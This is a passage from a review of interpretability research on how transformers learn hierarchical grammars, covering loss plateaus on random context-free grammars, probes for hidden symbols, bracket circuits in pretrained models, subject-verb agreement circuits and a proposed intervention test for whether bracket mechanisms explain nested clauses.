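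They also measured how changes to the hidden tree affected the network's last layer. In one test, they replaced a hidden symbol with a random one and regenerated its phrase. In the other, they kept the symbol but expanded it with a different rule. After each drop in the loss, the last layer responded strongly to a new symbol at the level just learned, but hardly at all to a new expansion of the same symbol. A network that had only memorized common token sequences should have responded to both.

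In these grammars, a token's position reveals which phrase it belongs to. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes this clue by giving every symbol fv two-part rules and fv² three-part rules. This creates local ambiguity, because the tokens `a b c` can match a three-part rule by accident when `a b` is a phrase and `c` begins the next one. A larger f makes these accidental matches more common.

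Parley and colleagues also propose a way to discover phrases without knowing where they begin. Their learner receives sentences together with the root symbol of each tree. It measures how every pair and triple of neighbouring tokens correlates with the root, then groups those with the same pattern of correlations, since they probably come from the same hidden symbol. It then treats the groups as the symbols of the next level and repeats the process. They prove that, for large vocabularies, this works with an amount of data polynomial in the typical sentence length. Convolutional networks and transformers needed about as much data as the theory predicts. Grouping by correlation is therefore a plausible account of what the networks do, but they were tested on predicting the root from labelled examples, not on predicting tokens.

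### Calculating the first plateaus

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) applies the varying-tree grammars to token prediction. The experiments use one grammar with three levels of rules, eight symbols per level and f = 1/4. Each symbol has 2 rules with two parts and 16 with three, and the two kinds are equally likely to be used. Sentences have 8 to 27 tokens, and their trees can take 1,872 shapes. The network must predict the last token of each sentence from all the tokens before it.

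For testing, Parley used only trees made entirely of three-part rules. These trees can produce about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ sentences, so the networks could not have memorized them all. The networks saw this tree shape roughly 33,000 times in training, since it occurs in one of every 8,192 sentences and they trained on 128 new sentences per step for about 2.1 million steps. Parley describes the shape as practically unseen because it is so rare, but the test shows only that the networks can handle new sentences. It doesn't show whether they can handle a new tree shape.

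A network that guesses uniformly among the eight tokens has a loss of ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The next simplest method predicts the missing last token from the two tokens before it. If all trees have only three-part rules, the last three tokens always form a phrase, and about vf = 8 × 1/4 = 2 tokens can complete it, which gives a loss of about ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

With varying trees, the last phrase may contain only two tokens. Suppose that the prefix ends in `a b`, that the legal triples beginning this way are `a b c` and `a b d`, and that the legal pairs beginning with `b` are `b e` and `b f`. A network that can't tell where the last phrase begins has to give c, d, e and f a probability of 1/4 each, for a loss of ln 4 = 1.39. If one token completes both a triple and a pair, it gets 1/2 and two others get 1/4, for a loss of 1.04. A token that completes a triple also completes a pair with probability f, so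 about half a token is on both lists on average. This gives a loss halfway between the two cases:

ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 0.69 + 0.75 × 0.69 = 1.21

Parley calls this bigram-trigram confusion, after the names for sequences of two and three tokens. The test sentences always end in a three-token phrase, but the network spreads its probability over both possibilities until it learns to recognize the boundary.

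These formulas replace the number of legal tokens with its average, which is accurate only if vf is large, and here vf is 2. An earlier step of Parley's derivation, which allows this number to vary, gives about 1.31 and 0.91 instead of 1.21 and 0.69. Parley reports that sampled grammars with these settings and the network's first plateau both agree well with the simpler formula for varying trees. But the approximation for fixed trees looks rougher, so the match with the second plateau needs more caution.

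Each further level of rules eliminates some of the remaining candidates. If N candidates remain after using one level, the expected number after the next is

1 + (v − 1)(16N − 1) / (v³ − 1)

where the first 1 is the correct token and 16 is the number of three-part rules per symbol. Starting from N = 2, this gives 1.42 and then 1.30 candidates, or losses of about 0.35 and 0.26. The formula is for fixed trees. For varying trees, Parley ran inside-outside with only the lowest two levels of rules and got almost the same value for the third plateau.

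### Matching the plateaus to hidden symbols

Parley saved one checkpoint for each stage and probed it for three hidden symbols in the test sentences. Here are the predicted losses and the symbol that becomes readable at each stage:

| Training steps | Predicted loss | What the prediction uses | Newly readable symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 1.21 | Previous two tokens, phrase boundary unknown | None of the three |
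| 16,384 | 0.69 | Previous two tokens, phrase boundary known | Parent of tokens 22–24 |
| 262,144 | 0.35 | The last nine-token phrase | Parent of tokens 19–21 |
| 2,097,152 | 0.26 | The whole sentence | Ancestor of tokens 1–9 |

Once the network identifies tokens 22 to 24 as a phrase, it can infer that the last three tokens also form one, since two legal triples rarely occur in a row by accident. This is enough to resolve the bigram-trigram confusion. Using the second level of rules also requires the phrase at tokens 19 to 21, and using the top level requires the nine-token phrases at the start of the sentence.

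Each linear probe read the vector at the last token of a phrase, the first position where the network can see the whole phrase. Parley trained the probes on 32,768 sentences and tested them on others. The three symbols became readable in the predicted order. Probing during training is more informative than probing only the finished network, because the theory predicted which symbol should become readable with each drop in the loss.

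One checkpoint per stage can't show whether a symbol became readable before or after the loss fell. Determining the order would require several checkpoints around each drop in loss.

Sentence length also gives the network a possible shortcut. Parley put padding in front of shorter sentences, and only a tree made entirely of three-part rules has 27 tokens. A network could infer the tree shape from the absence of padding, without recognizing the phrase at tokens 22 to 24. It had seen only about 256 of these 27-token sentences by the second checkpoint, so this exact rule would have been hard to learn by then, but length could still provide weaker clues. Shorter sentences that also end in two three-token phrases could test this. Parley tested the finished network on other tree shapes and found a similar progression through its layers, but did not repeat the analysis for the second checkpoint.

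### An upward and a downward pass

In 6- and 12-layer networks, Parley found signs of the inside-outside algorithm's order, up from the tokens and then back down. Probe accuracy for the hidden symbols rose until about the middle layer and then levelled off. A second probe predicted the missing token from the last position after each layer, which is like removing the later layers and training a new output layer. At the first two checkpoints, this probe stopped improving after a few layers. At the last two, it kept improving through the second half of the network, and the final checkpoint needed more layers than the one before it.

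Parley interprets the first half as the upward pass and the second as the downward pass. The upward pass is fairly well supported. The evidence for the downward pass is weaker, because the last position would also improve late if it only collected phrase symbols that other positions had already computed.

This task doesn't require a downward pass either. A network could get the same answer by running the upward pass once for each of the eight possible last tokens and comparing the eight sentence probabilities.

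A more direct test would be to look for the hidden symbols above the missing token. Token 27 is part of the phrase at tokens 25 to 27, which is part of the larger phrase at tokens 19 to 27. If the model makes a downward pass, the last position should contain probabilities for the larger phrase's symbol in an earlier layer than for the smaller one's.

Networks trained only on fixed trees were much simpler. In a three-layer network, the best possible loss for each stage could be read out after the layer with the same number, so one layer per level of the grammar was enough. Parley contrasts these networks with ones trained on varying trees, but those had six or twelve layers, and a three-layer network has little room for a separate downward pass. A fairer comparison would use six layers for both.

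Three layers did not seem to be enough for varying trees. Parley widened the vectors from 512 to 768 numbers to match the parameter count of the six-layer network, trained for about 10 million steps and tried several optimizer settings, but no three-layer network reached the final optimum. Parley conjectures that at least four layers are necessary. The failure makes this plausible but doesn't prove that no suitable three-layer weights exist. Six-layer networks trained more reliably, and 12 layers gave almost the same learning curve as six.

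The name "inside-outside" also implies more than the experiments can establish. At f = 1/4, sentences rarely have more than one complete tree, though many short stretches are ambiguous. A parser that marks phrases only as possible or impossible could therefore find nearly all the legal last tokens, and giving these equal probability would be close to optimal. So the low final loss is not evidence that the network weighs competing analyses, as it would have to after `1 2 1 1` in the grammar of Allen-Zhu and Li. Testing whether it does would require a larger f, at which several complete trees remain possible.

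All of Parley's internal measurements come from linear probes, without interventions on the activations. A useful intervention would be to take the part of the vector at token 9 that carries the first phrase's symbol and replace it with the corresponding part from another sentence, at different checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, the swap should change the predicted tokens in a way that the rules determine exactly. At the third, it should have no effect, because the network has not yet learned to use that phrase. The results also come from a single grammar setting and only from predicting the last token, so they may not apply to networks that predict every token.

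### What fixed trees make easier

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, compared all of a transformer's predicted probabilities with those of candidate algorithms throughout training. Each training sentence has 16 tokens, generated by a fixed tree with four levels. At each level, rules replace one symbol with two, and each rule has its own random probability. They also made simplified grammars by removing the upper levels. In the simplest, every token depends only on the root. In the others, tokens are also correlated within blocks of two, four or eight.

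Belief propagation gives the optimal predictor for each of these grammars. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on the full grammar, either to identify the root or to fill in a hidden token. As training progressed, the network's probabilities were closest first to those of the predictor for the simplest grammar, then to those for blocks of two, four and eight, and finally to those for the full grammar. Matching a sequence of probability distributions is stronger evidence than matching a sequence of losses, because different predictors can have the same loss.

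They found a more specific match by testing the same networks on sentences from the simplified grammars. Accuracy on these sentences rose at first, then fell as the networks learned about longer blocks, which the simplified sentences don't have. It settled at the full-grammar predictor's accuracy on the same sentences. The theory thus predicted both the networks' accuracy on the full grammar and how much accuracy they would lose by applying that grammar to the simplified sentences.

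In the networks trained on hidden tokens, attention also spanned short blocks in early layers and longer ones in later layers. Probes could usually identify a token's ancestors up to the level matching the layer number, but no higher. It is surprising that four layers were enough, since reaching the top takes four and going back down should take four more.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that a network can avoid the downward pass by storing more at each position. For instance, it could keep a table with an entry for each pair of hidden token and ancestor symbol, giving the probability of the visible tokens under that ancestor. Each layer would extend the table by one level. At the top, the network would predict the hidden token by adding up the entries for each possible token, weighted by the probabilities of the root symbols. The number of memory slots in their own construction grows with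 the square of the vocabulary size. With four symbols and four levels, it needs 28 numbers per position, and the trained networks had 128. They don't claim that the trained networks use exactly this method.

*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar progression in transformers that predict the next token. Early layers collect local patterns, and later layers combine them into a compact summary. The paper also constructs a network for grammars with two-part rules, and the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the sentence length. The trained networks' predictions and internal representations closely resembled the constructed network's.

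*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this solution as an upward pass followed by one final step. It takes L + 1 steps for a tree with L levels, while going up and back down takes 2L − 1, so a four-level tree takes five steps instead of seven. Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of artificial languages that had the same upper rules but different lower ones. Although all the trees had a fixed shape, some networks resembled the five-step solution and others the seven-step one. Which solution a network resembled depended on the amount of training data and the share of sentences that mixed the two languages.

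Fixed trees allow the shorter solution but don't guarantee that training will find it. In a separate test with varying trees, Doshi and colleagues found the up-and-down organization, in agreement with Parley. This agreement makes the pattern more credible, but we can't tell from the pattern alone whether varying trees caused it.

### Subgrammars that improve together

Results from the random grammars suggest that networks learn small phrases before larger ones. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Unraveling Syntax*. They divide a grammar into subgrammars, each consisting of a nonterminal and everything it can generate, and prove that a model's total divergence from the correct probabilities is the sum of the subgrammars' contributions.

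For example, suppose every sentence is an A followed by a B. A is equally likely to be `x` or `y`, and B is equally likely to be `u` or `w`. If a model gives `x` a probability of 0.8 and `u` a probability of 0.6, its divergence is 0.22 for A and 0.02 for B. These add up to 0.24 for whole sentences. If the model's predictions for B depend on which A came first, the divergence for B is an average over both cases.

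In a recursive grammar, small errors add up because the same rules apply many times in one sentence. Schulz and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar in which S becomes `x` with probability p and `(S and S)` otherwise. If the model handles S equally well in every context, its total divergence is proportional to 1 / (2p − 1). The same local error therefore adds five times as much to the total divergence at p = 0.6 as it would without recursion, and 1.25 times as much at p = 0.9.

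Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers on several unambiguous grammars and tracked how much each subgrammar contributed to the model's error. All the contributions fell together from the start of training, instead of one subgrammar reaching a low error before the next began to improve. The theorem that the total error is a sum of these contributions doesn't require this, since a sum can also shrink one term at a time. Schulz and colleagues prove that a model learns the subgrammars in parallel if training on one never makes it worse at another. They believe that their networks meet this condition because the networks are large relative to the grammars, but they did not test it.

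The order of training can influence what a network learns. Schulz and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 30 random starting points on a grammar resembling Python code. Some networks spent their first 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, on a single subgrammar, but all trained for the same total number of epochs. Starting with the subgrammar made the networks somewhat more alike, though not necessarily in the algorithm they run. The average similarity between the attention layers of different networks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.303 with the subgrammar phase and 0.249 without it. Starting with the subgrammar also lowered the final loss in some small networks, but not in larger ones.

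Schulz and colleagues call the parallel learning in their networks a striking contrast to the stagewise learning seen with the Random Hierarchy Model. They point out that those experiments score only the last token and use grammars without recursion. Their own networks predict every token, and averaging over positions could hide the stages because different tokens need different amounts of context and may improve at different times.

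The two approaches also divide the task differently. In the random grammars, the stages describe how much of the surrounding tree the network can use to predict one token. Schulz and colleagues instead divide the total error among the kinds of phrase. The network could improve on two subgrammars in parallel while going through the same stages within each.

Their two main example grammars also leave little to learn in the later stages of training. In one, S always expands into the same three kinds of phrase, and in the other it expands into just one of three. One phrase doesn't help predict what another contains in either grammar. In the random grammars, neighbouring phrases do help predict each other because only some combinations are legal, and the later drops in the loss come from learning which ones.

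The results would conflict only if both groups claimed to describe how a network learns small phrases and the larger phrases containing them in the same grammar. One could test whether the two accounts are compatible by training a network to predict every token in strings from a grammar whose trees vary, then measuring its error separately for each subgrammar and each level of context. If they are compatible, the network should learn symbols at the same level together and take longer to learn combinations of larger phrases.

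## Testing whether findings carry over to models of natural language

A finding about brackets can "carry over" to language models in three senses, and each needs its own evidence:

| What carries over | Example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The success or failure of a method | Probes find variables that the network doesn't use | The same method, tried in a language model on a variable whose role other experiments have established |
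| The existence of a mechanism | A head in a language model attends to the top of the stack | An intervention in a model trained on ordinary text, using brackets or similar input |
| The mechanism's role in grammar | The model uses this head to match verbs with their subjects | An intervention on natural sentences that causes the particular grammatical errors the mechanism predicts |

Failures of a method carry over more easily than successes. If a probe gives wrong results when researchers know the right answer, they have no reason to trust it when they don't. But a method that works on a network with two layers and one head may fail on a model with hundreds of heads. Some of the warnings already have support beyond toy networks. For example, the depth probe that worked on an untrained Pythia-1B shows that false positives also occur in larger models. The other two kinds of transfer are harder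 to establish.

### Bracket circuits in models trained on text

Wang and colleagues found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on the Pile. To their knowledge, nobody had found one in a model of natural text before. The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward steps.

Wang and colleagues began their search with the local learning coefficient, which estimates how tightly the data constrain a network's weights. It is low if the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss. They refined it to measure a single head, or the whole network on a chosen kind of data. They also measured heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, so that the text contained only the simpler patterns such a network can learn. The coefficients of several first-layer heads on this text began to fall partway through training. Perhaps these heads were shifting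 from simple patterns to supporting heads in the second layer.

To see what each head does, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average value. From 100,000 samples of text, they collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and a program sorted these tokens by pattern. A token counted as a bracket pattern if it closed an earlier bracket and everything between the two was correctly nested. "Bracket" here includes quotation marks and word pairs such as "neither … nor" and "Why … ?". Three heads stood out (the number before the colon is the layer, counted from zero):

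| Head | Share of bracket patterns | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:5 | 98% | Brackets, quotation marks and other symbols |
| 1:3 | 43.2% | Word pairs |
| 0:7 | 23.4% | Much the same symbols as 1:5, with more diffuse attention |

The two second-layer heads attend mostly to the opening token. But the 98% score is not evidence of a stack, because pairs with nothing nested inside them also count. A head that had learned only that `(` makes a later `)` more likely could score just as well.

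The better evidence comes from a test on artificial sentences with parentheses. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, but only in the input to head 1:5. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested parentheses and had little effect on unnested ones. The timing also fits, since head 0:7 handled other patterns at step 8,500 and had begun to handle brackets by step 50,000.

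This roughly matches the two-layer algorithm of Yao and colleagues, in which the second layer needs information from the first to find the right bracket. It is also some evidence against a plain counter in head 1:5, because a head that only compared the numbers of `(` and `)` wouldn't need that information. However, the test changed five first-layer heads at once, so we don't know whether they supply depth, a mark for brackets that have already been closed, or something else.

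Ji and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a stack-like code exists in a larger pretrained model, Pythia-1B. The model learned to close brackets only partially, from the source code and other text in the Pile, but among the four closing brackets it ranks the right one first at 86% of positions. When Ji and colleagues removed 24 directions for the stack's slots and bracket types, accuracy on closing brackets fell sharply. The mechanism therefore exists in a model that wasn't trained on Dyck strings. But the test inputs were still Dyck strings, so the experiment doesn't show what the 24 directions do when the model processes a program or a sentence.

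Real code also differs from Dyck strings in how it is tokenized. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested pretrained models on lines such as `print(str(123`, where the model has to add the missing parentheses. Their tokenizers encode a run of one to four closing parentheses as a single token, so the model has to determine the exact depth in one step. All the models were perfect with one or two missing parentheses. Most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

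With only one type of bracket, depth alone determines the answer. Finding that a network trained on a Dyck language does not use depth at its last step therefore gives no reason to expect the same of a code model.

*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) adds a clue about the method these models use. When CodeLlama had to supply three closing parentheses, it failed only on prompts with nine to eleven opening ones. A head that averages over the parentheses, counting each opening one as +1 and each closing one as −1, would have this weakness. After four opening and one closing parentheses, the average is 3/5, and one more closing parenthesis lowers it to 2/6, a drop of 0.27. After eleven and eight, the same step lowers it from 3/19 to 2/20, a drop of 0.06. The paper conjectures that counting becomes harder as the numbers grow. But lines with eleven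 opening parentheses are presumably also rare in code, so the errors could instead come from having too few training examples.

### Agreement between subjects and verbs

Code marks nesting with explicit brackets, as formal bracket languages do. Ordinary sentences mostly lack them, so researchers usually test nesting there with subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not with "cabinet", which linguists call an attractor.

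Sharma and colleagues ran a small pilot on this task with the same architecture as their Dyck networks. Each input has one subject, up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns are randomly singular or plural, and a final verb token, where the network has to classify the subject as singular or plural. Networks from four random starting points reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy, regardless of the number of attractors.

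As with brackets, most of the networks depended on a single attention link, from the verb to the subject. Sharma and colleagues found that patching in clean activations restored the right answer only after the second layer's attention. They also report that, on unfamiliar sentences, a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural stayed at least 99% accurate, while a probe for the attractor count failed completely (R² = −12.3). They present this as another case of a variable that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. However, they report only probe scores for the attractor count, and it is a poor counterpart to nesting depth because no plausible solution needs it.

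This pilot doesn't test a language model, because Sharma and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on the templates. The templates deliberately leave out the extra cues that English provides. The task also may not require hierarchy. Constant accuracy across attractor counts rules out a network that copies the nearest noun. But if the subject is always the first noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet", a head that attends to the first noun gets every sentence right. The pilot shows that the methods work on a second retrieval task, but it provides little evidence about how pretrained models handle nested clauses.

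In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, an early study of a pretrained model, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) examined subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. They found that one attention head writes the subject's number into the residual stream at the last position as a single direction, which a few neurons in the final feed-forward layers then read. When they used the direction found in English to intervene on Spanish sentences, the model switched between singular and plural verbs. The intervention caused the specific error they predicted, which is good evidence for the last step of the computation. It doesn't show how the model decides which noun's number to pass on, the step where nesting would matter.

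More recent tests cover many more models but don't get much closer to answering that question. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in six models from five families, using 29 languages. The heads that restored the right verb ending were similar across the 24 languages that mark agreement on the verb, and less similar in the four that don't. English, which marks only the third person singular, fell in between and was closer to the first group exactly when the verb changes.

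Each prompt is an explicit request for a conjugation, with the pronoun directly before the verb. This keeps every word in the same position when the pronoun changes, which patching requires. But no noun comes between subject and verb, so the model can answer correctly without parsing the sentence. Part of what the shared heads compute may also be specific to grammar exercises.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests subject-verb agreement in sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb. It extracted 75 circuits from five models, using three draws of sentences for each of five word-frequency conditions. On average, the circuits kept between 89.5% and 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model, but their connections differed. Circuits for common and rare words differed about as much as two circuits for the same kind of words, so most of the differences seem to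 be noise from the extraction. A researcher who compared one bracket circuit with one agreement circuit could easily mistake this noise for a difference in mechanism, so the comparison needs several circuits of each type, extracted from different draws of sentences.

### Training on brackets before training on text

One can also ask whether learning brackets helps a model learn language. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained transformers briefly on a formal language and then on English web text, a procedure they call pre-pretraining. In the main experiments, models with 160 million parameters trained on about 665 million tokens of English:

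| First trained on | Effect on loss for English |
| --- | --- |
| Shuffle-64, where types may cross | Largest improvement |
| Dyck-64 | Second-largest improvement |
| Dyck-1 | Smaller improvement |
| Strings repeated once, such as `123123` | No improvement at any duration |
| Random strings | Worse than no first phase |

Training first on Shuffle-64 or Dyck-64 helped more than training first on the same amount of English. Too much training on either was harmful, and 500 steps worked best for Shuffle-64. A one-billion-parameter model trained first on Shuffle-64 reached the final loss of a model trained without this phase using 33% fewer tokens in total, 1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion. Hu and colleagues calculated that each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

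The benefit of training on a formal language depends on its rules as well as its surface statistics. Hu and colleagues also generated strings that did not follow Shuffle-64's rule but matched its frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples. Training on these strings helped less than training on Shuffle-64 itself, though matching triples helped more than matching pairs.

They had predicted that a language would help if it is hierarchical and has a C-RASP program. The results only partly support this. Dyck-64 helped more than Dyck-1, even though Dyck-1 meets both conditions and Dyck-64 has no C-RASP program. This could be because Dyck-64 has 128 token types and Dyck-1 has only two. Shuffle-64 also helped, and it requires one counter per bracket type but no stack, so the models' gains from it did not come from learning to find the top of a stack.

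Hu and colleagues then checked whether the attention heads that had learned the brackets were still used for English. After the first phase, they used pruning to select the half of the heads that mattered most for Shuffle-64. They then trained the full model on English and ran it with only the selected heads active. The model performed better this way than with random sets of the same size or with the other half. On BLiMP, a test that compares grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones, pruning reduced accuracy on word endings more than on syntax and meaning, as one would expect if the selected heads deal mainly with structure.

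The same heads matter in both phases, but they could be doing different things in each. They may be important for English only because they were the first to learn anything useful. One way to test this is to train first on repeated strings, which did not lower the loss, and select heads in the same way. If those heads were equally important for English later, reuse would not be specific to brackets. Even clear evidence of reuse would apply only to models trained on brackets first, because ordinary language models start with text and may never form the same circuit.

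### Reasons to expect natural language to be different

The simplest objection is that predicting English may not take much parsing. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even a tiny network can learn a grammar taken from English quite well. A language model could therefore predict most words from nearby ones, and its average performance would hardly show whether it can do more. Low loss is thus not good evidence that a model parses. The model may still parse, because a large training set contains many sentences in which nearby words lead to the wrong prediction, and those are the sentences to test.

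Natural language also contains cues from meaning, which bracket strings lack. In "the keys that the man dropped were rusty", a model can link "rusty" to "keys" because keys rust and men don't, and probes can pick up the same cues. Researchers can remove many of these cues by using nouns that fit the verb equally well, or invented words with ordinary endings.

Nesting in human language is also shallow. English verbs agree mainly in number, which has two values, so with about three levels of nesting, agreement is closer to Dyck-(2,3) than to Dyck-(20,10). Stack-like attention developed consistently on Dyck-(20,10), but attention patterns varied between networks on Dyck-(2,4). If the size of the language explains this difference, we should expect agreement circuits to vary too, and counters or memorized cases become plausible mechanisms. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model has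 to handle many other dependencies at the same time, and programs and formulas nest more deeply than sentences do.

It is also uncertain how much of a text's structure comes from trees. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "tree-grams", which predict the next token by merging the vectors of neighbouring tokens, level by level, and passing the result back down. The researchers set the context length and vector size, and the network learns what the merged vectors contain. They trained tree-grams mainly on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model.

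For contexts of up to about eight tokens, tree-grams came close to the lowest loss that seems possible. With longer contexts, up to the maximum of 32 tokens, deep transformers did better than tree-grams. Das and colleagues note that the gap might shrink with better training methods.

Merging neighbours in a hierarchy is an effective way to summarize a short context. But in the basic version the same tree applies to every sentence, so these trees are not parse trees. Seven different tree shapes reached nearly the same loss. When the network could choose among 36,720 combinations of merges, it concentrated on a few, but which few depended on the random seed. Das and colleagues therefore draw no linguistic conclusions from the shapes. A hierarchical model can predict text well without following the structure of the sentence, so a good fit between a language model and some tree-shaped computation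 is weak evidence that the language model parses.

Large models also use the same components for many tasks, which makes ablations hard to interpret. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted each vector that a head or layer adds at a given position as one operation, and kept only the vectors that were large compared with the others arriving at the same point. About 0.1% of the operations were enough to recover the most probable next token. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads reading 100 tokens, that is about 5,000 of five million operations.

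This small core lies mostly in the earlier layers and varies little between inputs. Removing a head in the core could disrupt agreement, spelling and factual recall together, so the drop in agreement would be weak evidence about how the model handles grammar. Kervadec and colleagues selected operations by size, not by their effect on the output, so the core may not be exactly what the model depends on. The problem remains, though, and the best response is to swap one variable's value instead of removing a whole head, and to check that unrelated predictions stay the same.

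Adding more operations, which increasingly come from attention in later layers, mainly refines the probabilities of the other tokens. Parley sees a parallel with networks trained on random grammars, in which the middle layers hold the hidden symbols and later layers refine the prediction. The parallel is loose because the smallest subgraphs in Kervadec and colleagues' study seem to capture shallow facts such as word frequency, and a model without any grammar could also start with a rough prediction and improve it.

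### A procedure for testing transfer

Testing whether a bracket mechanism explains grammatical behaviour requires a prediction that could be wrong. If a language model handles relative clauses as the two-layer algorithm handles brackets, it should treat a subject as an opening bracket and its verb as the matching closing bracket. At each verb, the model should therefore retrieve the most recent unmatched subject. In "the keys that the man has dropped are", it should retrieve "man" at "has" and "keys" at "are".

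The next step is to choose sentences on which this rule and simpler ones disagree. The table compares it with three rivals. One uses the first noun and another the nearest noun. The mixed rule uses a noun that comes directly after "that the" if the verb follows immediately, and otherwise the first noun:

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | First noun | Nearest noun | Mixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
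| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | is | are |
| The keys that the man | has | have | has | has |
| The keys that the man has dropped | are | are | is | are |
| Behind the doors, the key that the men have dropped | is | are | are | are |

The mixed rule gets the first three right without a stack and fails only on the last. Someone could add another exception to cover that case, so correct answers alone can't rule out every such rule, but they do show which alternatives are still worth testing. The sentences should come in matched versions that differ only in whether each noun is singular or plural, and some should use invented nouns. Some should also be much longer, because the tree-gram results show that a model can predict well from about eight tokens without adapting its tree to the sentence.

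Then comes the intervention. It isn't enough to change the number stored at "keys" and watch the verb change, since every rule that uses "keys" predicts the same. The intervention has to change which noun the model retrieves. After "The keys that the man", two subjects are waiting for their verbs, and after "The keys that the man has dropped", only one is. If the model has a code for this count, the investigator can find it with a probe, copy it from the shorter beginning into the last position of the longer one, and leave everything else unchanged. The rules then make different predictions:

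| Rule | Verb before the swap | Verb after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest subject still waiting, found by depth | are | is |
| First noun | are | are |
| Mixed rule | are | are |

Setting the count back to two should make a stack-like mechanism retrieve "man" and produce "is", which matches the swapped count but is wrong for the sentence. If the sentence has "men" instead of "man", the model should still produce "are" after the same swap. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce both results.

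A null result needs more care in a large model than in a two-layer network. The model may compute the count in one layer and use it in the next, so the investigator has to try the swap at different layers. The model may also copy the subject's number to later words in its early layers, so that no single head retrieves it at the verb. The investigator may need to change several places together, as with the overlapping components in Pythia-1B. The experiment also needs the usual controls for interventions and a check that predictions on ordinary text don't get worse.

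The most direct way to build on the bracket work would be to find the directions on bracket strings and test them on sentences without refitting them. Ji and colleagues' 24 directions in Pythia-1B are an obvious place to start. If removing them made the model choose the wrong verb form after nested clauses, but not after simple subjects, the model would be using part of the same mechanism for brackets and nested clauses. If removing them disrupted bracket matching but not subject-verb agreement, the stack-like code in Pythia-1B would matter for brackets but would not explain how the model handles nested clauses.
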